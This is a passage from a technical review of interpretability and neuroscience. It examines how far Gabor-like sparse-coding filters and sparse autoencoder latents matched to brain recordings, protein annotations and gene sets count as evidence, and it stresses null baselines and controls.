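Ringach did not conclude that the theories were wrong. The shape of a learned filter depends on which images the researcher chooses, how they prepare them and which algorithm they run, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. He also suggested that squared error might be the wrong measure of a good reconstruction, and that the purpose of simple cells might not be to represent the whole image.

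In *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, Loxley (2013) required every basis function to be a Gabor function and let the algorithm learn the functions' parameters from natural images. Learning had the greatest effect on size, elongation and stripe width, which became strongly correlated with each other. Learning seemed to bring no benefit for orientation or phase. Size, elongation and stripe width are therefore the better test of whether natural images have shaped a set of filters. The model correctly predicts some properties of simple cells, but it cannot show that learning leads to Gabor functions because it assumes them.

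### Models that came closer

Three years after Ringach's study, Karklin and Lewicki, in *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, argued that the basic models leave out an important regularity. In a natural image, a patch with high contrast makes many units strongly active at once, so their strengths are not independent even when they are uncorrelated. Karklin and Lewicki added a second layer that sets the expected size of many strengths together:

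$$\log \boldsymbol{\sigma}^2 = B\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\sigma}^2$ holds the variance of each unit's strength, $\mathbf{v}$ holds a few higher-level variables, and $B$ holds the learned weights between them. For example, a single variable in $\mathbf{v}$ could raise the variance of every unit in one part of the patch.

Karklin and Lewicki trained their model and ordinary sparse coding on the same 20 × 20 patches, without whitening, and fitted Gabor functions to the resulting filters. Ordinary sparse coding produced mostly small filters, with narrow stripes and a phase near 90 degrees. Their model's filters covered a wider range of sizes and phases. They consider the even spread of phases a better match with biology. It agrees with earlier measurements in cats, but the phases of Ringach's macaque cells were clustered. Their model also produced too few of the coarse-pattern filters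 that are common in V1.

Karklin and Lewicki's results support Ringach's warning about image preparation. Without whitening, most of the ordinary basis functions contained only one cycle of the wave, so they did not have too many stripes. Karklin and Lewicki also note that their new filters resemble those that ordinary sparse coding learns from whitened images. A good part of the likeness to V1 may therefore come from whitening the images before training.

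In 2007 Rehn and Sommer published a sparse coding model that limits how many units can be active, and it reproduced the full diversity of simple-cell receptive field shapes, including blobs. But the model isn't an obvious account of how the brain learns, because learning each connection would require information about the receptive fields of many distant cells.

Sharpness of tuning remains a problem for other sparse models. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) compares several ways of enforcing sparsity. With 500 units, every method gave mostly sharply tuned units, which respond only to a narrow range of orientations. Macaque cells are spread much more evenly between sharp and broad tuning.

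### Other routes to oriented filters

Even a close match with V1 would not show that sparsity was responsible. Olshausen and Field got qualitatively similar results with three sparsity penalties. They also listed several other algorithms that seemed capable of producing such filters, and in the companion paper they expected that maximising independence would work too. ICA, which maximises independence, does reliably learn localised, oriented filters from natural images.

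Methods less closely related to sparse coding also produce edge-like filters. If a clustering algorithm sorts whitened image patches into groups and averages each group, many of the averages look like edges. Training a network on labelled photographs can also produce edge filters, as it did in AlexNet. Some researchers have derived similar filters using only pairwise correlations and a requirement that each filter be local or symmetric. Loxley mentions a 1986 model by Linsker in which orientation selectivity developed from uncorrelated random input, without any images.

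The simplest explanation for the likeness is that most of these methods share their training data. Photographs are full of edges, so many ways of summarising small patches will find them. Linsker's model suggests that the structure of a network can also be enough to produce the likeness.

Units with similar-looking filters can behave differently. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) compared a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse coding network. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, but the sparse coding units responded more selectively. In the sparse coding network, units with overlapping filters inhibit each other, whereas a unit's response in a one-step encoder does not depend on the other units' responses.

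The two directions from the earlier example show that a unit's pattern alone does not determine its response. Suppose that one unit has the pattern (1, 0), another has (0.6, 0.8), strengths cannot be negative, and the penalty is very small. The first unit responds to the image (1, 0) at strength 1 in both a one-step encoder with weights of (1, 0) and a sparse coding network. If the image changes to (1, 1), the first unit still responds at 1 in the one-step encoder. The sparse coding network represents most of the image with the second unit, at strength 1.25, and the first unit drops to 0.25.

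### How much orientation adds to efficiency

Oriented filters might still be special if they made a code much more efficient. Many researchers had proposed that V1 cells are oriented because this reduces redundancy, the amount by which one output can be predicted from the others. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how large the reduction is. For a set of filter outputs $\mathbf{y}$, the redundancy is

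$$I(\mathbf{y})=\sum_k h(y_k)-h(\mathbf{y})$$

where $h$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. If the outputs are independent, the entropy of the whole equals the sum of the separate entropies and $I$ is zero. The entropy of the whole is very hard to estimate. Eichhorn and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling every set of filters so that it left this entropy unchanged. The difference in redundancy between two sets is then just the difference between their sums of separate entropies.

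The comparison has to separate the filters' orientation from simpler kinds of efficiency, such as removing correlations between outputs. Removing these correlations eliminates much of the redundancy, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, because any rotation of uncorrelated outputs with equal variance is also uncorrelated. ICA uses the rotation that makes the outputs most independent, which gives the filters oriented shapes that a random rotation does not produce.

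ICA reduced redundancy by only about 3% more than a random choice, for both grey and colour images. Earlier studies had estimated its advantage over methods based on correlations at around 20% for grey images and over 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues also compared ICA with principal component analysis for compressing images, and found that ICA's reconstructions had a larger error for a given amount of information.

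They then fitted a model in which the shape of the filters makes no difference. It assumes that, once the correlations are removed, the probability of a response depends only on its overall size and not on its direction. This model has two parameters, yet it fitted the data significantly better than the one behind ICA. Natural images evidently contain a lot of structure beyond pairwise correlations, but the orientation of the filters contributes little to capturing it. Differences in contrast between patches would produce structure of this kind.

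The 3% figure applies to linear filters. Compression is also unlikely to be V1's purpose, because V1 has far more cells than the optic nerve has fibres. The result removes one reason for treating oriented filters as a sign of an especially good code, though it does not show that orientation is useless to an animal.

### Testing whether sparsity helps recognition

Computer vision researchers hoped that sparse features would make objects easier to recognise. Rigamonti and colleagues found no study that had properly tested this, so they ran one. They took the version of Olshausen and Field's algorithm in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), adapted it to whole images, and used it to learn a set of filters. They then extracted features from each image, averaged them over small areas, and trained a classifier on the averages.

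One method extracted features by convolution, which slides each filter over the image and records the match at every position. The other searched for sparse filter strengths that would reconstruct the image, which takes far longer. Both methods used the same filters, so comparing them isolated the effect of sparse activity.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they also added noise to see when sparsity might help. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier recognised. "Best sparse" is the sparse setting that did best in each condition, and "sparsest" is the one with the fewest active features:

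| Noise added | Convolution | Best sparse | Sparsest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 69.4 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
| Strong random noise | 60.3 | 63.5 | 59.9 |
| One random line | 48.5 | 47.0 | 31.8 |
| One to three random lines | 35.2 | 33.5 | 15.1 |

Sparse activity helped only with strong random noise. When the noise consisted of lines, the few active features in the sparse code represented the lines instead of the object. On clean images, convolution did at least as well as the sparse search with every set of filters. It also did at least as well with the learned filters on Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs in 101 categories.

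Accurate reconstruction did not predict good recognition either. Matching pursuit, the step-by-step search that also did poorly on planted features, reconstructed images about as accurately as the other sparse method at the same sparsity but gave much worse recognition. Rigamonti and colleagues suspect that it fits details peculiar to each image, so the representations of two truck images have less in common.

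Filters learned with a sparsity penalty did better than random ones, even when convolution extracted the features. But a standard hand-designed set, mostly oriented edges and bars, did almost as well after whitening. The experiments did not include filters learned without a sparsity penalty, such as those from ICA. The advantage over random filters may therefore come from having oriented filters of any origin, rather than from sparsity.

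### What the likeness is worth as evidence

Suppose somebody trains a dictionary on photographs and its filters look like V1 cells. How much more likely is the dictionary to be interpretable? Let $G$ be the finding that the filters are Gabor-like, and let $R$ be the claim that the dictionary is interpretable. In odds form, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(\text{not }R\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid R)}{P(G\mid \text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}$$

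The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how often interpretable dictionaries have Gabor-like filters divided by how often other dictionaries do. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures here are invented for illustration. If 90% of interpretable dictionaries and 80% of the others have Gabor-like filters, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who gave a dictionary a 50% chance of being interpretable should raise that to 53% after finding Gabor-like filters in it.

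As with null baselines, finding Gabor-like filters in a dictionary is weak evidence that it is interpretable when most other dictionaries have them too. Their absence is more informative. On the same figures, 10% of interpretable dictionaries and 20% of the others would lack them, so their absence would lower the probability that the dictionary is interpretable from 50% to 33%.

Ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would have a combined ratio of about 3.2, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 76%. Repeating the experiment with ten dictionaries trained on natural photographs provides less evidence than that. The results are not independent, since edges in the photographs can explain all ten.

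Even a stricter comparison may not show that a dictionary is interpretable. Few models match Ringach's whole distribution of shapes, but a match is evidence of interpretability only if interpretable dictionaries achieve it more often than others do. If 3% of each group matched, a match would not be evidence either way. There is no obvious reason to expect a difference, because the wiring, energy supply and evolutionary history of a monkey's cortex have little to do with whether a person can understand a filter.

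### Where the comparison is useful

The same match can be strong evidence for a different claim, that V1 cells form a sparse code for natural images. A theory of this kind should predict the shapes of the cells' receptive fields. If a correct theory would predict Ringach's distribution half the time and an incorrect one 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a match would raise a 50% probability to 91%. These figures are also invented, but they show why the mismatch Ringach found mattered and why others tried to fix it.

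Predicting how cells respond is a stronger test than matching the shapes of their receptive fields. In *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* (2021), Wu, Rockwell and colleagues used recordings from two awake macaques that had seen thousands of black-and-white patterns. Some were bars and gratings, but most were more complex shapes, such as corners, curves and crosses. They excluded cells that responded to few of the patterns, leaving 781 cells from one animal and 632 from the other.

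The researchers first learned a sparse code from natural scenes by sliding small patterns over the images. This method produced corners, curves and centre-surround shapes as well as edges. They fixed 24 of the 64 learned patterns as the first layer of a small network, then trained the rest of the network to predict a cell's responses. A comparison network used Gabor functions at three sizes and eight orientations as its first layer.

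The networks with the sparse code predicted the cells' responses better, particularly for cells that earlier work had identified as preferring complex shapes. The sparse code's patterns came from natural scenes, not from the recordings, so this is a success for the theory. The advantage may be somewhat larger than it would have been with ordinary images, because most of the test patterns contained the corners and curves that Gabor functions lack. The result also means that similarity to a Gabor function is an incomplete measure of similarity to V1.

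Oriented filters are easier to interpret because they act directly on pixels. A person can look at one and see that it detects a vertical edge, then check this by showing the unit vertical and horizontal edges. A decoder direction in the middle of a language model can't be viewed this way. The advantage doesn't depend on whether any cell has the same shape as the filter. The blobs that Ringach found in V1 are as easy to understand as the edges, so leaving them out of a dictionary makes it match the cortex less well without making it harder to interpret.

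## Comparing latents with brain recordings and biological databases

Researchers can compare an image filter's shape with a receptive field by eye, but a latent deep inside a network has no visible shape, so they compare activity instead. They show the same photographs or sentences to a network and to people in a brain scanner, and look for latents whose activity correlates with the brain's responses. For models of proteins and cells, they compare latents with databases of known biology. Most of these matches are far above chance, but that alone does not show that the autoencoder contributed to them.

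### Matching units to voxels

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares voxels with autoencoder units using a method called SAE-BrainMap. The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. The voxels cover nine areas, from V1 to areas that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes, words or food.

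Mao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on every layer of six vision models, with 16 units for each dimension of the layer. For a vision transformer with 12 layers of 768 dimensions, this gives 147,456 units in total. Each unit and each voxel has one value per photograph. The researchers correlated the units' values with the voxels' values and matched each voxel to its most similar unit.

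The highest similarity, the 0.76 given in the abstract, came from the best voxel in one person across all the models. Each voxel's best match averaged only 0.24. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for 58% of the variance, and one of 0.24 for about 6%. Some of this gap is due to noise in the scans. If only 30% of a voxel's variance is a repeatable response to the photograph, no model can exceed a correlation of 0.55 with that voxel.

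The method also leaves out the sparse code, because Mao and colleagues used each unit's value before the ReLU, when it can still be negative and is almost never zero. If a unit's values follow a bell curve and the ReLU lets through only the top 1%, the sparse latent's activity has a correlation of only 0.22 with the unit's value before the ReLU. A voxel could follow the unit's value closely on the 99% of photographs for which the latent is zero.

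### What random directions would score

Pure noise cannot explain the result. By the earlier formula for chance correlations, the best of 147,456 noise units would reach a correlation of at most about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs. Even the best of ten billion unit-voxel pairs would reach only about 0.07.

But any method that starts from a good vision model can easily beat noise. Before the ReLU, each autoencoder unit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and researchers have long known that such sums can predict responses in visual cortex. A better control would keep the layer and replace the autoencoder's directions with random ones.

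A rough calculation shows what this control might score. Let $R$ be the correlation between a voxel and the best possible weighted sum of the layer's values. For any other direction $\mathbf{u}$,

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x},\,\text{voxel})=R\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{u}$ and the best direction, after rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. Mao and colleagues also fitted weighted sums directly, and the average correlation was 0.34. Taking that as $R$, the best of 147,456 random directions would score roughly as follows:

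| Dimensions along which activations effectively vary | Best cosine | Best correlation with the voxel |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Random directions would do as well as the autoencoder's if most of the variation lies in about 30 dimensions, but much worse if it is spread evenly over all 768. This calculation treats all 12 layers as one space, so it cannot replace running the control.

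Mao and colleagues make comparisons with fitted weighted sums and two earlier ways of assigning layers to voxels. None of these is a null baseline, and they report no comparison with random directions or an untrained network. An untrained network would test whether the match depends on anything the vision model learned. A comparison with the model's own neurons would also be useful. All three missing comparisons could use the existing recordings.

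The photographs that activate the matched units are the best evidence that the units are meaningful. In the last layer of CLIP, a model trained to pair images with captions, the unit most similar to the face area responded most strongly to faces. The units for the body, scene, word and food areas also had fitting top images. A person could reasonably name the units after these categories, but the names are less surprising because any direction picked for its correlation with face-responsive voxels will tend to have faces among its top images. The method was less successful in two other models, whose last-layer units lacked the expected preference for bodies, scenes and words.

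Even a correct match between a unit and a voxel doesn't show which property they share. Suppose a voxel has a correlation of 0.3 with the presence of faces, and a unit detects skin-coloured regions, which have a correlation of 0.8 with faces. If faces are the only link between them, the unit and the voxel will have a correlation of 0.24. Researchers could test whether the voxel responds to faces or to skin colour by using photographs in which one appears without the other.

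In *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), an autoencoder trained on features from the vision model DINOv3 predicted brain responses less accurately than the paper's own method, which uses a set of visual prototypes. The leading latents for a brain area that responds to scenes mostly represented outdoor scenes, but the autoencoder captured the preferences of brain areas only roughly.

### Training the autoencoder on brain scans

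An autoencoder can also learn from the scans, making each decoder direction a pattern of voxels. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) did this for each visual area in the same eight people. To name the patterns, they listed about 1,300 visual concepts and had a vision-language model label every image with the concepts it contained. A pattern's score for a concept depends on how many of the images that activate the pattern most have that label, as a share of those images. For rare concepts, the score can be up to twice this share, so a concept can pass the threshold of 0.5 when it appears in just over a quarter of those images.

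They compared the autoencoder with single voxels and three older methods. Because each person saw only about 10,000 photographs, they also used a neural network to predict responses to 120,000 more. The table gives the average number of concepts for which at least one pattern scored above 0.5:

| Method | Measured scans only | With predicted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
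| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

The autoencoder was far ahead of ICA with measured scans alone, but its lead nearly disappeared with predicted scans. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, it kept a clearer lead with predicted scans, finding 51 concepts to ICA's 34. In another test, Wasserman and colleagues trained every method on both kinds of scan but used only measured scans to choose and score the top images. A single ICA run covered 10.4% of concepts in that test, while a single autoencoder covered 5.6%. These results make it hard to say that autoencoders are the better tool here, though the two methods found partly different concepts and did best together.

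Predicted scans are less noisy than measured ones, which probably explains why they helped so much. But they come from an artificial network, so a pattern learned from them may reflect that network rather than the brain. Measured scans provide a check on this. Wasserman and colleagues used one half of the images to choose a pattern's concept and the other half to score it.

They also tested the effect of sparsity. The largest autoencoder covered 25.0% of concepts with the strongest sparsity penalty. With no penalty, which makes it an ordinary autoencoder, it still covered 18.2%, almost three quarters as many.

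Their comparison across people shows why overlap scores need a null baseline. For the fusiform face area, the overlap between the concepts found in two people averaged 0.73, but this was not significantly higher than the overlap when they assigned areas to people at random. Many of the same concepts evidently turn up in several visual areas. For the extrastriate body area, the overlap of 0.84 did exceed the baseline.

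The autoencoder's patterns tended to form compact patches on the cortex, although it received no information about where the voxels were. This result is harder to attribute to the labels, and it suggests that the patterns reflect something about the brain's organisation. Wasserman and colleagues still say that newly found patterns will need targeted experiments, such as scanning people while they view images designed to separate one concept from others that usually appear with it.

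### Readable directions without sparsity

Readable directions in the brain can be found without sparse coding. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used k-means to sort activations into groups and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were, according to an image-comparison network. This score agreed moderately well with human judgements in the early layers of one vision model.

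In an image classifier, the k-means directions scored higher than both single neurons and a sparse autoencoder's directions. Klindt and colleagues then applied k-means to recordings from macaque visual cortex and to human fMRI. In both, the resulting directions were easier to interpret than single neurons or voxels. The researchers suggest that the brain may use superposition.

The fMRI result is weak evidence for that, because a voxel mixes the activity of many neurons. A direction that separates the mixture may not reflect how individual neurons represent images. The macaque recordings avoid this problem, but an interpretable cluster could still come from the choice of images. If an experiment includes many pictures of faces and many of round objects, responses that preserve any visual similarity will form groups that a person can name.

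Klindt and colleagues checked this in the artificial network by repeating the analysis before training. The k-means directions were already more readable than single neurons. Colour best predicted which images would activate these directions before training, but object category became a much better predictor afterwards. An untrained network can therefore serve as a baseline for readability in general, while the shift from colour to category is evidence of learning.

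The k-means directions also carried over better than single voxels from one scanning session to the next. Averaging alone could produce much of this advantage, because it reduces noise. If a single voxel's responses correlate at 0.3 between two sessions, the average of ten such voxels with the same underlying response and independent noise would correlate at 0.81. A fair test would compare the k-means directions with random groups of the same number of voxels.

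### Latents and language areas

Comparing brain responses with dense language-model activations can be criticized for relating one black box to another. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used latents to make the comparison interpretable. Eight people listened to 200 sentences in a scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2b, averaged each latent's activity over the tokens in a sentence, and selected a small set of latents to predict each voxel's response. They always included surprisal as a predictor, which is higher when the language model assigns the words a lower probability.

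With a Matryoshka dictionary, an average of 18 latents predicted a voxel's response nearly as well as the full activation of 2,304 numbers. Both did better than a control with mismatched features, so their accuracy depends on the sentences and not just on a flexible fitting method. But for voxels that respond most to hard-to-process sentences, surprisal alone did as well as either, so a high score there would not be evidence that the brain shares the model's features. For voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meanings, the latents added a good deal to what surprisal predicted.

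With about 32,000 latents and only 200 sentences, the best latent could reach a correlation of around 0.3 by chance, so Lepori and colleagues measured accuracy on sentences they had not used to select latents. To name what a voxel responds to, they refitted the model on all the sentences and looked at which latents it selected.

The same latents often recurred across people. One latent for scenes and locations helped predict 156 of the 160 voxels in the "abstract" group, presumably because those voxels respond less when a sentence describes a place. This consistency is encouraging, but everyone heard the same 200 sentences, so an accidental link in them would also recur across people.

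Two of the frequent predictors have nothing to do with meaning. They are active only on the first token of every sentence. If such a latent has an activity of 10 on that token, its average is 2 for a five-token sentence and 1 for a ten-token one. Averaging over tokens, as the researchers did, therefore turns the latent into a measure of sentence length. The prediction is real, but it doesn't show that the brain represents first tokens or that the language model counts tokens.

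Lepori and colleagues also found that the dictionary's general latents predicted brain recordings better than its specialised ones. Of the nine frequent predictors they list, seven come from the innermost 128 latents. They take this as a sign of a deeper correspondence between brains and language models. The small number of sentences could partly explain the pattern, because a latent that is active in only one of 200 sentences can predict almost nothing, whether or not the brain has a similar feature.

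### Ranking models by likeness to the brain

The results from Mao and colleagues show how much the choice of score affects which model ranks as the most brain-like. Researchers often base this ranking on a single score per model. The first column below gives the average similarity between each voxel and its best unit. The second gives the average for fitted weighted sums. The third uses representational similarity analysis to test whether the matched units' directions have the same arrangement as the fitted weights, which Mao and colleagues treat as the ground truth.

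| Vision model | Best unit | Fitted weighted sum | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer | 0.233 (1st) | 0.275 (1st) | 0.188 (6th) |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.231 (2nd) | 0.190 (6th) | 0.357 (3rd) |
| MAE | 0.225 (3rd) | 0.223 (5th) | 0.501 (1st) |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 (4th) | 0.264 (2nd) | 0.194 (5th) |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.207 (5th) | 0.259 (3rd) | 0.216 (4th) |
| SAM | 0.198 (6th) | 0.242 (4th) | 0.371 (2nd) |

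Mao and colleagues note that CLIP models have the highest similarity to the brain, but the CLIP transformer comes last by arrangement and the CLIP ResNet comes last by fitted weighted sum. The scores in the first column also differ by only 0.035 from first to last, while the CLIP transformer's score ranges from 0.188 to 0.281 across people.

The fitted sums also seem wrong. A single unit is a weighted sum in which all the other weights are zero, so on the same layer and images the best fitted sum should do at least as well. For MAE and the CLIP ResNet, the fitted sum did slightly or considerably worse. The fitting may have been incomplete, or the two columns may come from different photographs. In either case, part of the ranking is due to the procedure rather than the models.

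Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that even if a model of the brain predicts held-out data accurately, it may not have learned the brain's functional organisation. They propose generating images that maximise the predicted response of one brain area, then checking whether the images match what that area is known to respond to. Their images for the face area contained face-like features, and those for a scene area contained straight lines. This tests the model further than an accuracy score does, but it does not show whether a real brain would respond to the images in the same way.

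He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps explain why prediction is not enough. Marr separated what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Two cash registers can compute the same totals even if one represents numbers in decimal and runs on gears while the other uses binary and runs on silicon. Similarly, a latent and a voxel that respond to the same photographs may produce those responses in completely different ways, and later stages may use them for completely different things.

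Intervention can at least show what the artificial network does with a matched latent. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, 2026) studied models that process video, sound and text together, using brain recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They accept that a high score does not establish a shared mechanism. As a null baseline, they shifted one recording in time relative to the other. This preserves the slow rise and fall of each signal, which can produce correlations by itself, but breaks the link to the video. The matched latents scored higher than every shifted baseline.

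Zhang and colleagues then set the matched latents to zero. In all three models they tested, brain prediction fell by more than it did when they zeroed control latents with similar activity. This was partly to be expected, because they had chosen the matched latents for their ability to predict the brain. The effect on the model's own task is more informative. In one of the three models, Qwen3-Omni, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark fell by 9.6 percentage points, so the latents matter to that model. They claim no such effect for the other two, although those models' latents also matched the brain. Removing latents from a model also cannot show that the brain uses the corresponding activity, since showing that would require intervening on the brain.

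### Protein databases

Protein databases are closer to the labelled concepts that researchers use for language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Swiss-Prot, a human-curated database, records which stretches of a protein form a binding site, a structural motif or a functional domain. Each annotation can serve as a yes-or-no label for every amino acid.

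Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot. They counted a match when the F1 score exceeded 0.5, but calculated recall over domains instead of amino acids. Suppose a latent is active on five amino acids in every 100-amino-acid domain of one type, and nowhere else. Ordinary recall would be 5% and F1 would be 0.10. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it, so recall and F1 are both 1. This is sensible for a latent that marks where a domain begins, but a match does not mean that the latent is active throughout the domain.

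Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The autoencoder had 10,240 latents and the layer only 320 neurons, so the gap is smaller as a share of units, at 25% and 14%. The variety of annotations is better evidence for the autoencoder. Its latents covered up to 143 different concepts and the neurons at most 15, though a larger set of units also has more chances to match.

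Simon and Zou also trained autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with randomised weights, a control that SAE-BrainMap lacks. Latents for individual amino acids still appeared, but no latents matched the more complex annotations. This is strong evidence that matches with those annotations depend on what ESM-2 learned.

A latent can match a binding-site annotation without representing binding in general. Related proteins have similar sequences and often have a binding site in the same position, so a latent that recognises one family's sequence around that site would also match the annotation. This is a realistic possibility, because *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 uses both general latents and latents specific to protein families. Testing each latent on families that were not used to select it would help to distinguish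 general latents from family-specific ones.

Errors in the database can also make a good latent look worse. If curators have not yet recorded a binding site, a latent's correct detection of it counts as a false positive. Simon and Zou therefore propose using latents to find missing annotations. Confirming such a site in a laboratory experiment would be much better evidence than another match with the same database.

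Annotations don't show whether ESM-2 uses a latent to make predictions. Simon and Zou tested this for latents that respond to regularly spaced glycines, a pattern found in collagen. Increasing the latents' activity made the model more likely to predict glycine at other positions in the pattern. This shows that the latents can influence predictions, but the pattern is simple and lies in the sequence itself. A similar test of a binding-site latent would need to show that changing it alters the predicted amino acids at the site and has little effect elsewhere.

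### Gene sets in single-cell models

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. A latent from such a model is naturally described by a list of the genes on which it is most active. Researchers can compare this list with curated gene sets, such as the genes known to take part in cell division, by counting the genes the two share and calculating how often a random list would share at least as many.

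Chance matches are common when there are many gene sets. Suppose there are 20,000 genes, a latent's list contains 50 of them, and a gene set contains 200. A random list of 50 would share 0.5 genes with the set on average, and would share five or more only about once in 7,100 attempts. But if a researcher compares the latent with 5,000 such sets, about 0.7 of them will match this well by chance. A count of latents with at least one match therefore means little unless the threshold for a match is adjusted for the number of comparisons.

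Correcting for this does not remove the tendency of genes in the same pathway to be active in the same cells. Because of this tendency, grouping genes by their raw activity, without a model, will recover many known gene sets. The comparison therefore needs both the raw data and an untrained copy of the model as baselines.

A gene set also does not record which gene controls which. Expression of two genes may rise together because one activates the other or because a third activates both, and a latent that is active on both genes would match the set in either case. Experiments that switch off one gene in living cells can distinguish these explanations. If a latent captures regulation, silencing the controlling gene should change the latent's activity in the direction that the known targets predict, and silencing an unrelated gene should not. To show that the model uses the latent, researchers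 would still need to change the latent inside the model and check the model's predictions for those targets.
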